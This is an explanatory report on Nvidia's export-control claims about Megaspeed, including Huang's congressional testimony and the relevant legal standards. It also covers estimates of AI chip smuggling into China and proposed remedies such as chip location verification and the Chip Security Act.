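In November 2025 Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion", according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. He has also said that the company had "repeatedly tested and sampled data centers around the world", according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. The sampling claim is better than the one in May because it refers to a check, but its value depends on how Nvidia chose the sample. Only a sample drawn from the supplier's delivery records can reveal missing servers, because a sample of the machines on site leaves them out.

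On October 29, 2026, Huang said that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments of Nvidia chips "and counted every one", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says ties to company under spying probe were 'normal'*. He thought the US government had counted them too. He also called Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed "normal and not unusual", although Nvidia had by then been refusing to sell to it for 16 months.

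### The two statements to Congress

Huang gave a written statement to House committees on December 1, 2026, and another to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. In the House statement, he says he believes Nvidia "has complied with all applicable export control and national security laws" (CBS News, *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*). The Senate statement does not include that sentence (CBS News, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*).

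Huang also changed what he wrote about Megaspeed. He told the House that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed did not divert chips to China. Two days later he told the Senate that he "did not believe" it was diverting them, and that he had seen recent media reports raising more questions. The later statement describes his past belief rather than Megaspeed's conduct.

The Senate statement was shorter and Huang cut other passages too, so the missing sentence does not amount to a confession. At the hearing he still insisted that Nvidia had complied with all US export control laws, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*. But companies usually take more care over a prepared text than over an answer to a hostile senator, so the omission is worth asking about.

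In both statements, Huang said he believed Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China or would do so. This is a version of "we did not knowingly sell", and it is limited in several ways. A seller can be aware of a high probability of diversion without believing it will happen. "Customer" may leave out companies that bought from Nvidia's customers. "To China" leaves out sales to Chinese-owned companies in other countries, which also need a license. Huang was also stating only his own belief about what everyone else at Nvidia believed.

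The value of that belief depends on how much he knew. In an 11-hour interview on December 1, Huang answered "I don't know" or "I don't recall" 260 times, according to a summary released with the transcript and reported in The Business Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang asserted lack of knowledge about Megaspeed, chips*. He also confirmed in the interview that he had been aware of evidence of chip diversion by early 2026. His later claim to have counted every chip concerned only Megaspeed, so it does not necessarily contradict that statement.

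### Nvidia's defense

At the Senate hearing, Huang said publicly for the first time that he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were reaching China illegally. He said the problem lay with "our customers' customers' customer", several sales away from Nvidia. That fits most of the criminal cases, in which prosecutors say the diversion happened after Nvidia's direct customers had sold the chips on. Nvidia is not a defendant in any of them. WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports, citing an unnamed person, that the company has received Justice Department subpoenas but is not seen as a target.

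Nvidia also took some precautions that the law did not require. It had buyers' sites in Taiwan inspected before delivery, although prosecutors say its own manager subverted one of those inspections. It also stopped selling to Megaspeed. Huang told senators that servers often stayed in boxes at data centers for weeks or months before anyone installed them, and that "we got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, then put Megaspeed on the no-sell list in June 2025. BIS's guidance similarly asks sellers to refrain from a sale while a red flag remains unexplained. Nvidia gave up a customer that had bought billions of dollars' worth of its chips, and Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing, still hasn't been charged.

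The no-sell decision doesn't prove that Nvidia knew of diversion. A careful company might stop selling if it saw a 20% chance of diversion, and if BIS treated every refusal to sell as an admission, companies would be slower to refuse. Dan Traficonte, who studies US-China technology competition at Northeastern University, told CBS News that a customer could have got away with diverting Nvidia's chips even if the company had done everything in its power to track them.

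Huang's account of the boxes makes his October claim harder to accept. Either Nvidia saw the rest of the boxes later, or "deployments" meant only the chips that Megaspeed had installed, in which case the count would have left out the chips that Megaspeed didn't want to show. Huang also told senators that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The EAR's standard of knowledge doesn't require proof, and his answer doesn't address how probable Nvidia thought smuggling was.

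The period before June 2025 probably matters most to Nvidia's legal position. Huang testified that he learned in 2024 of a US investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. Even without a finding, an investigation is a reason to ask a customer more questions. Nvidia's best evidence would be records, from when he learned of it until June 2025, of what it asked Megaspeed, how Megaspeed answered, and which orders Nvidia approved.

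### What Huang could have learned privately

Jensen Huang had another possible source of information. He testified that he had a personal relationship with Alice Huang, then a Megaspeed executive, that began in late 2024 and lasted about a year. US officials suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the allegation, prosecutors have not charged her, and Jensen Huang says he did not believe she was a spy.

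The relationship matters for export controls only because BIS can treat what one employee knows as the company's knowledge, and Huang ran the company. He said that his business team managed the Megaspeed account and that he couldn't recall when he learned of the no-sell decision. He also said that she called him for help when Singapore authorities, who were concerned about Megaspeed's activities, detained her. If she told him nothing else about the business, the relationship adds little to what Nvidia knew. But he did not report the relationship to the board, so the directors could not ask him what she had said.

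Nvidia's lawyers also knew about the detention. In late summer 2025 Tim Teter, the company's top lawyer, called Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, to ask whether BIS had been involved, according to people cited in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's top lawyer Tim Teter heads into lawmakers' grilling on compliance*. Nvidia says Teter did not know about the relationship at the time.

### The senators' case

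Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, had challenged Nvidia's denials months before the hearing. In a March letter posted on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026), they argued that public reporting already contradicted Huang's May 2025 statement when he made it. Singapore was already investigating, and Malaysia's imports of AI chips had risen by more than 3,000% in a year. The import figures are weak evidence by themselves, because honest companies were also building data centers in Malaysia. But together with the Singapore case, they meant that the claim of "no evidence" could not be defended.

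At the hearing, Warren asked Huang whether Nvidia's chips were in fact being diverted at the time he publicly denied it. Huang answered that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed diverted chips. Warren had asked about all of Nvidia's chips, so Huang was defending a narrower claim than the one he had made in public.

*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Warren accusing him of lying about having counted Megaspeed's chips, because they were "now reportedly popping up illegally" in Shanghai. Bloomberg had found evidence of restricted Nvidia chips in a Chinese data center linked to Alice Huang. That doesn't establish that the chips came from Megaspeed, but their serial numbers could, if investigators can get them.

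Senator Dave McCormick, a Republican and former chief executive, asked why Nvidia hadn't wondered about its rapid growth in Singapore. Huang replied that "knowing our customers' customers is harder to do", and McCormick asked, "Were you even trying?" (Alabama Public Radio, *Alabama Senator Britt takes part in pointed questioning of Jensen Huang*, 2026). As a legal accusation, McCormick's question would allege only carelessness, which is not enough to establish knowledge under the EAR.

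Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Huang of "willful blindness" to the connection between his chips and national security, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). The Supreme Court's test for willful blindness in *Global-Tech*, which Mast was not applying, requires deliberate steps to avoid the truth. Cutting off Megaspeed looks like the opposite of that. A prosecutor would need evidence such as an instruction to stop asking about the boxes while orders continued.

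### The general counsel's account

Teter answered questions from House members in private on December 2, so the public knows his answers only from what lawmakers said afterwards. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said Huang had described Teter as the person in charge of export compliance and that Teter had replied, in effect, "it really wasn't him". Meeks concluded that Nvidia "had no real person in charge", according to Daily Sabah's *Nvidia lawyer says alleged Chinese spy sought job at chipmaker*.

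Nvidia had a trade compliance team, and Teter made the decision about Megaspeed. But if nobody was responsible for combining what the sales staff, inspectors and lawyers had learned, "we know of no diversion" would mean only that no single person had drawn that conclusion. Mast also complained about the company's controls, but said that Teter "knew all the answers" and in many cases gave detailed accounts of customers and their ties to the Chinese government. Those answers suggest that Teter was well prepared, but they also make it harder for Nvidia to say that it couldn't see beyond its direct customers. If the committee releases the transcript, it should show whether Teter knew those details at the time of the sales or learned them later.

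### When the claim itself breaks the law

A company can break the law by what it says about a sale, even if the sale was legal. Section 764.2(g) of the EAR forbids false or misleading statements to BIS or another US agency during an investigation, in export paperwork, or in order to carry out an export. It also treats a company's statements as continuing in effect, so a company that told BIS in March that its customer had no Chinese owner must notify BIS in writing if it learns otherwise in September.

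This rule doesn't clearly cover a remark to a reporter. Banks and Warren therefore asked Commerce to determine whether Nvidia's leaders had made false statements to officials as well as to the public, and whether those statements had influenced license decisions. Commerce would have to compare Nvidia's private assurances to officials with what Nvidia's staff knew at the time.

Lying to a congressional investigation is itself a crime, but Huang's wording gives him some protection. To prove that "it is my belief" was a lie, prosecutors would have to show that he believed something else. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a literally true but misleading answer is not perjury, and that the questioner has to press for a clear answer.

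Investors can sue over public statements. A proposed class action filed on November 9, 2026 covers people who bought Nvidia's securities between October 9, 2025 and November 8, 2026. The complaint alleges that Nvidia misled them by saying that a review had found no diversion and that its dealings with Megaspeed were "normal", according to Anews' *Nvidia faces shareholder lawsuit over CEOs ties to suspected Chinese operative* (2026). These are allegations, and the plaintiff faces a difficulty in proving that the statements caused investors' losses. Nvidia's shares fell by about 4% on the day the suit was filed, after Huang had admitted infidelity and the board had announced an investigation. Nvidia can argue that the news about Huang caused the fall, rather than new evidence about diverted chips.

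The Supreme Court considered a company's claim of legal compliance in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts were legal, and the government later sued over some of them. The Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed the opinion, such as its lawyers' disagreement. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, uses the same approach in fraud suits like the one against Nvidia. An investor could therefore ask whether "we found no diversion" was misleading because it omitted that Megaspeed had kept Nvidia from seeing some of the boxes.

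Plaintiffs must also show that the speaker meant to deceive or was extremely reckless. In an older case about how many chips Nvidia had sold to cryptocurrency miners, the Ninth Circuit let investors proceed partly because they alleged that Huang received detailed sales reports and watched the data closely. *Nvidia Cases Potential Impact On Securities Class Actions*, by Labaton, a law firm that represents investors, describes the ruling. Investors may use the same argument against an executive who says he did not know where a large customer's chips were.

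Super Micro faces a similar suit. Bloomberg Law's *Supermicro Investor Sues Over Affiliates' AI Smuggling Charges* (2026) reported that an investor accused the company in March 2026 of failing to disclose illegal sales to China and weak compliance procedures.

### Who answers for compliance at Nvidia now

In November 2026, while Huang was briefly out of office, Nvidia created a board committee for national security and export controls, made up of three directors and led by Suzanne Nora Johnson. It will meet at least quarterly and hire outside experts. Under the original plan, the compliance team would report directly to both the committee and the interim chief executive.

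When Huang returned on November 23, Nvidia said it would also hire a chief compliance officer, who would report to another board committee. A week later it changed the plan, and the officer will now report to Huang and the full board, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang*. Nvidia was still considering candidates at the time.

Adrian Balfour, who runs a corporate advisory firm, said in The Straits Times' *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Jensen Huang, raising governance concerns* that it is normal for a compliance officer to report to both the chief executive and the board, and that the critical question is who can hire, fire and set the pay of that officer. The Super Micro case shows why this matters, because prosecutors say a board member there worked to lift the compliance team's holds on shipments. An officer whom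 only the board can dismiss would have much less to fear in refusing a large order against the chief executive's wishes.

Nvidia also promises to check customers' sites after delivery, according to Business Today's *Nvidia creates new security and compliance roles as it tightens checks*. These checks could better support Nvidia's future compliance claims, particularly if it publishes how many sites it visited and how many visits customers refused.

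### Turning an assertion into something an outsider can check

In a letter of June 1, 2026, also on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren asked Nvidia's audit committee which records supported the company's claim of "no evidence", and whether anyone independent had evaluated its compliance program. A good compliance statement would answer both questions before anyone asked. Suppose a server maker has been saying, "We comply with all export control laws and have found no diversion." With invented figures, it could say this instead:

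> From January to September 2026 we shipped 2,000 servers containing advanced AI chips to customers outside the United States. BIS licensed 1,200 of them, and our lawyers concluded that the other 800 did not need a license. In October an outside auditor, who reports only to our independent directors, picked 60 of the 2,000 at random from our shipping records and asked to see them at five days' notice. The auditor found 54 at the declared addresses and confirmed the identity of their chips. One customer would not open the crates said to contain the other six, and we do not know where those servers are. We have stopped sales and service to that customer and informed BIS. Apart from that customer, the auditor found no sign in our files that our staff were aware of a high probability of diversion. The auditor did not check who uses the servers remotely. We will correct this statement if we learn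 that any of it is wrong.

BIS could compare the license figures and the report about the crates with its own records. A lender or a large customer could ask the auditor to confirm the result. Anyone could calculate that if the auditor couldn't see 10% of a random sample, the company probably couldn't account for between 75 and 410 of its 2,000 servers. The company could instead have described the same audit by saying that it had sampled data centers around the world and found no diversion.

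The longer version reveals more, and the company's lawyers would probably object that it gives BIS evidence of a red flag and invites lawsuits. But BIS would already have the report about the crates, and the company would have stopped selling before it published anything. The short version is riskier for the company if the crates turn out to be empty. A better reason for caution is that publishing the refusal could warn a customer under investigation, so the company should first ask BIS whether to delay that part. If BIS asks it to wait, the company should also hold back the claim that it has found no diversion.

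## How many chips get through, and whether stricter checks would stop them

Estimates of how many advanced AI chips have reached China start from the cases that journalists and prosecutors happened to find, and the hardest part is guessing how many they missed. An auditor can estimate how many servers one company has lost by drawing a random sample from its shipping records, but nobody has done this for all the advanced AI chips sold abroad.

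### Counting in H100-equivalents

Smuggled chips range from old A100s to new B300s, so researchers convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power. They divide a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* An A100 counts as about 0.3 of an H100 and a B200 as about 2.3. Dividing each chip's TPP by the H100's gives the same ratios.

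The measure ignores memory and the speed of the connections between chips, so it undervalues chips such as the H20, which Nvidia designed for China with little computing power but fast memory.

### The estimates

In October 2023 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled chips into China that year, or perhaps a few thousand (CNAS (2023)). The trade seems to have grown quickly after that. Gregory Allen, a researcher who testified to a House committee in 2025, said that large-scale smuggling of H100s was under way by early 2024. He added that by mid-2024 journalists had interviewed people from eight smuggling networks, each of which showed evidence of deals worth more than $100 million.

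For CNAS (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Among listings that stated the seller's stock, those for servers averaged about 1,200 chips and those for separate cards about 400, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. Grunewald and Fist warned that these figures were probably unreliable because sellers can advertise chips they don't have. Using a statistical model that also drew on press reports, they estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips entered China in 2024. The median estimate was about 140,000, according to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025).

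*Diversion and resale*, published by the research group Epoch AI in April 2026, gives a larger estimate of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, with 90% confidence. The median of 660,000 is roughly a third of China's AI computing power, and about as much as the American company xAI had at the time. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

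### Why the ranges are so wide

Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many chips get through. One, the diversion estimate, starts with chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, excluding attempts known to have failed. These total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, including 141,000 from the Super Micro case and 111,000 from Megaspeed.

The Megaspeed figure is the weaker of the two. Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, and Nvidia had cataloged about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treats the other 50,000 as missing, but its model includes the possibility that none went to China. If all of those were found in Megaspeed's crates, the total from known cases would fall by about 40%.

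The biggest uncertainty is how much smuggling has gone undetected. Epoch AI guesses that investigators and reporters have found about 25% of all smuggling, with a range of 10% to 80% (one of its notes gives an upper limit of 60%). It based the guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. In a simplified calculation that assumes 130,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, the total would be about 160,000 if those cases were 80% of all smuggling, 520,000 if they were 25%, and 1.3 million if they were 10%.

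The resale estimate starts in China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers advertise them. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells, following the CNAS method. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. Multiplying the low ends gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million. The model then adds chips that buyers import without a dealer.

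The diversion estimate has a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the resale estimate has a median of about 700,000. Epoch AI averages the two, giving more weight to the diversion estimate, which produces a narrower range than either estimate has alone. The narrower range is reasonable if the two estimates go wrong for different reasons. But both depend on press reports, some of which cover the same chips, so the published range may be too narrow.

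The table gives the medians, with 90% ranges in parentheses, as Epoch AI compiled them.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

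The agreement among the CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS method.

Customs records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At $300,000 per eight-chip server, the difference would pay for about 85,000 chips. The records are consistent with smuggling but don't prove it, because the two customs services may classify the same goods differently or disagree about which country they came from.

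### Comparison with the prosecuted cases

The Super Micro servers work out to about $17,700 per H100-equivalent. At that price, the chips in Epoch AI's median estimate would be worth about $12 billion, with a range of $5 billion to $28 billion.

The three largest American prosecutions, Super Micro, Earthmade and Hao Global, involve about $3 billion of servers and chips. That is a quarter of the $12 billion, but it only weakly supports the 25% detection rate because Epoch AI used two of those cases to make its estimate. The $3 billion also includes goods that agents stopped and servers that prosecutors have not specifically traced to China. Without them, the figure is under $1 billion. Defendants have admitted to even less. Hao Global's plea deal, for example, covers 1,776 H100s.

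The Earthmade case is a useful test of Epoch AI's estimate because prosecutors announced it five months after the estimate was published. The servers, worth more than $300 million, allegedly went to China in 2023 and 2024. If they all contained H100s at the price in the indictment, they held about 8,500 chips, which would add only 3% to the chips in Epoch AI's list of known cases. But the case shows that a scheme of that size can stay out of public view for two years.

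### More inspectors

The administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027, nearly double its 2026 budget. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, argue that even this would not be enough. They rate on-site inspections as highly effective but too expensive for routine use, and suggest that private auditors do some of the work under a BIS accreditation program, which does not exist yet.

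More staff would probably help most by making BIS faster. In the Super Micro case, the Commerce Department's inspection came seven months after the largest alleged shipments. An earlier visit might have stopped later orders, though it could not have recovered those servers.

### Reporting resales

The law doesn't generally require a company that resells chips to report the sale. Avellar and Grunewald propose a BIS registry that would record the serial number and owner of each chip. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes that BIS certify distributors and that chips travel only with approved logistics companies, which would report on the chips they carry.

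Smugglers could lie to a registry, as they allegedly did to suppliers. But the lie would be on record and could conflict with other records, such as a request from Shenzhen for a spare part for a chip registered in Bangkok. A registry would also need help from foreign governments to cover resales abroad.

BIS could use the registry to pick chips at random and ask their owners to send them to a US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. Avellar and Grunewald think the burden on data centers would be small, since operators already replace faulty chips. The operators of one group of 1,056 chips replaced about 0.45% a year. A smuggler could fly a chip back from Shenzhen in time, but would first have to persuade the Chinese buyer to take it out of a working server. That would be difficult to do repeatedly. Embassy staff would also need training to recognize a replica.

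### Paying informants

The bill that would let BIS pay people who report violations could make smuggling riskier without BIS adding many agents. The markup on a B300 server in China is almost $500,000, and the maximum civil penalty for exporting one illegally is about $1 million. If BIS caught one smuggler in four and fined each the maximum, fines would average $250,000 per smuggled server, about half the markup. Fines alone would make the trade unprofitable only if BIS caught more than half of the smugglers and could collect the money, which is unlikely when they live in China.

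Prison is a stronger deterrent for people American or Taiwanese police can reach. A reward for tips increases the risk for everyone in the scheme, because any driver or warehouse worker who sees a false label could report it. BIS would still need people to investigate the reports.

### How a chip can report its location

The remedy that Congress has debated most is to make chips report where they are. The usual method measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal:

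1. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number, as it would in an auditor's test, and returns it. Nobody could have prepared the answer in advance because the number is new.
3. The landmark stops the clock. Light in an optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 kilometers of distance.
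4. Other landmarks do the same, which narrows down the area where the chip can be.

Suppose a chip should be in Kuala Lumpur, about 320 kilometers from a landmark in Singapore. If the chip's answer to a signal from the landmark arrives 6 milliseconds after the signal was sent, the chip is at most 600 kilometers from the landmark. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so an answer from there over fiber would take at least 26 milliseconds. If a smuggler left a computer in Kuala Lumpur to pass the signal on to Shenzhen, the answer would only be slower.

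The test can prove that a chip is near a landmark. Grunewald told Transformer, for *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away". But a slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is in China. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be in Shenzhen or on a congested network in Kuala Lumpur.

The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports location checks, puts their median error at about 60 miles. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the error at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Either is accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to show whether servers have moved to another company in the same city. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying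 Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that chips near a border need greater accuracy. If a chip takes 3 milliseconds to answer a landmark server in Taipei, it could be on either side of the Taiwan Strait.

Location checks are cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. CSET found location checks more cost-effective than physical inspections and recommends combining them with a small number of in-person visits.

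Smugglers have several ways to attack the system. If it assumes signals travel at ordinary internet speeds, a fast private cable can make a distant chip look closer than it is. Someone who controls a landmark can falsify its measurements. Someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key and let another machine answer for it. To guard against this, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by small differences in their hardware, a method that has worked in small tests.

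The simplest way to evade a location check is to disconnect the chip, so the system depends on what happens when a chip doesn't respond. Chips in a shipping crate can't respond either, and neither could the servers that Company-1 was supposedly storing. The seller would need a rule, such as visiting any site whose chips have been offline for a month. Offline chips would also affect what the seller knows. If its records showed that 400 of a customer's chips had gone offline soon after delivery, BIS would have a good argument that shipping 400 more without asking why was conscious disregard.

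Even a correct answer doesn't show who is using the chip over the internet.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software that can do some of this. It announced the service in December 2025 as an optional way for data centers to monitor the health of their chips. The customer installs a program that sends readings to Nvidia but cannot change how the chips run. According to a technical post by Nvidia in May 2026, the program also collects signed evidence from each chip, which the company compares with the expected values every day or on request. This confirms that the chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its built-in software. The system also uses communication delays to assess location, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

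On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would make the software mandatory for "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, but Megaspeed alone had imported at least 136,000. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what will happen to a company that refuses, according to Voltgrid News.

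The signed checks work only on Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and B300, and the newer Vera Rubin generation. They don't work on the H100 and H200, which account for much of the alleged smuggling, although researchers have run a basic version of the location test on an H100. The requirement also doesn't cover American front companies or companies that claim to be buying servers for their own use, as Company-1 did.

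Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the reseller International Computer Concepts, told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that his company would use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software if it helped customers get approval for chips. But he said that honest customers in Malaysia now face another layer of compliance, and he worried about "vilifying an entire region".

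### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require checks like these, but as of December 5, 2026, neither the House nor the Senate has passed it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on March 26, and The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* lists passage by both chambers as pending. Some accounts wrongly say the House or Congress passed it in March 2026.

The act's supporters have since tried to attach it to the annual defense bill. The House passed a version of that bill without comparable provisions, while a proposed Senate amendment included them, according to Kasanmascheff (2026) in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last negotiator to agree to include the act in the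 final bill. Both chambers still have to pass that bill and the president has to sign it. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law.

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. A July 2025 draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), accepted alternatives to timing signals, including regular on-site audits or an American company's certification that its chips were all accounted for. If the final text keeps the certification option, the act's value will depend on how strictly Commerce checks the certificates.

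The same package includes two other measures. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad. The Match Act would push US allies to limit sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

Nvidia has long opposed built-in controls, arguing that a "kill switch" or hidden access for governments would give hackers a way in (Nvidia). The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill of that name, says the text forbids such features. But the sentence it quotes only bars reading the act as *requiring* a kill switch or a mechanism that disables a chip outside a permitted area, which doesn't stop a company from adding one. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that badly designed rules could still make foreign customers trust American chips less.

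An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but Nvidia now advertises its own version, which weakens that objection. Supporters argue that tracking could help exports, because officials could allow sales to countries like Malaysia with less fear of diversion. If they are right, reliable location reports might eventually replace some of the licenses that BIS began to require in November.

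### Are the controls worth their cost?

Supporters of the controls argue that smuggling is an expensive way to equip a data center. Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times their original price and come without repairs or support from Nvidia. On the median estimate, Chinese buyers would have paid an extra $6 billion to $12 billion through 2025. The controls also seem to hinder Chinese AI development. The CAIS Action Fund says that DeepSeek's chief executive has called chip controls the biggest barrier to Chinese progress in AI. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable.

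The same estimates can also support the other side. If smugglers supplied a third of China's computing power, the controls have raised its price without cutting off the supply, and a company as large as Alibaba could afford to pay double. Smuggled chips may even have cost less per unit of computing power than the chips China could buy legally. Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion of H20s, with computing power equal to about 220,000 H100s, or about $82,000 per H100-equivalent. Smuggled chips cost about $35,000 per H100-equivalent even at double the original price. This comparison exaggerates the difference because H20 buyers were also paying for fast memory, but it helps explain why smuggling grew.

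The chip industry complains that export controls prevent sales. Nvidia tells investors to expect no revenue from China. Equipment makers could also lose a lot, since the Dutch company ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China. Chinese customers who can't buy from Nvidia may buy from Huawei instead, which can spend the money on better chips. Supporters of the controls answer that each chip sold to China is one fewer for American companies, but this is true only while Nvidia can sell every chip it makes. The controls did not prevent the original sale of chips that were later smuggled, because the first buyer paid for them, but stricter checks might.

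The number of chips that Washington allows China to buy may matter more than the number smuggled in. The roughly 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong count as one H100-equivalent each, so together they have nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI thinks smugglers delivered through 2025. If Beijing lets them in, stopping all further smuggling would still slow China down, but mainly by denying it Blackwell and newer chips. If Beijing keeps them out, it will be giving up a large amount of computing power, perhaps to protect its own chipmakers, and smuggling will remain an important source of Nvidia hardware for Chinese companies.
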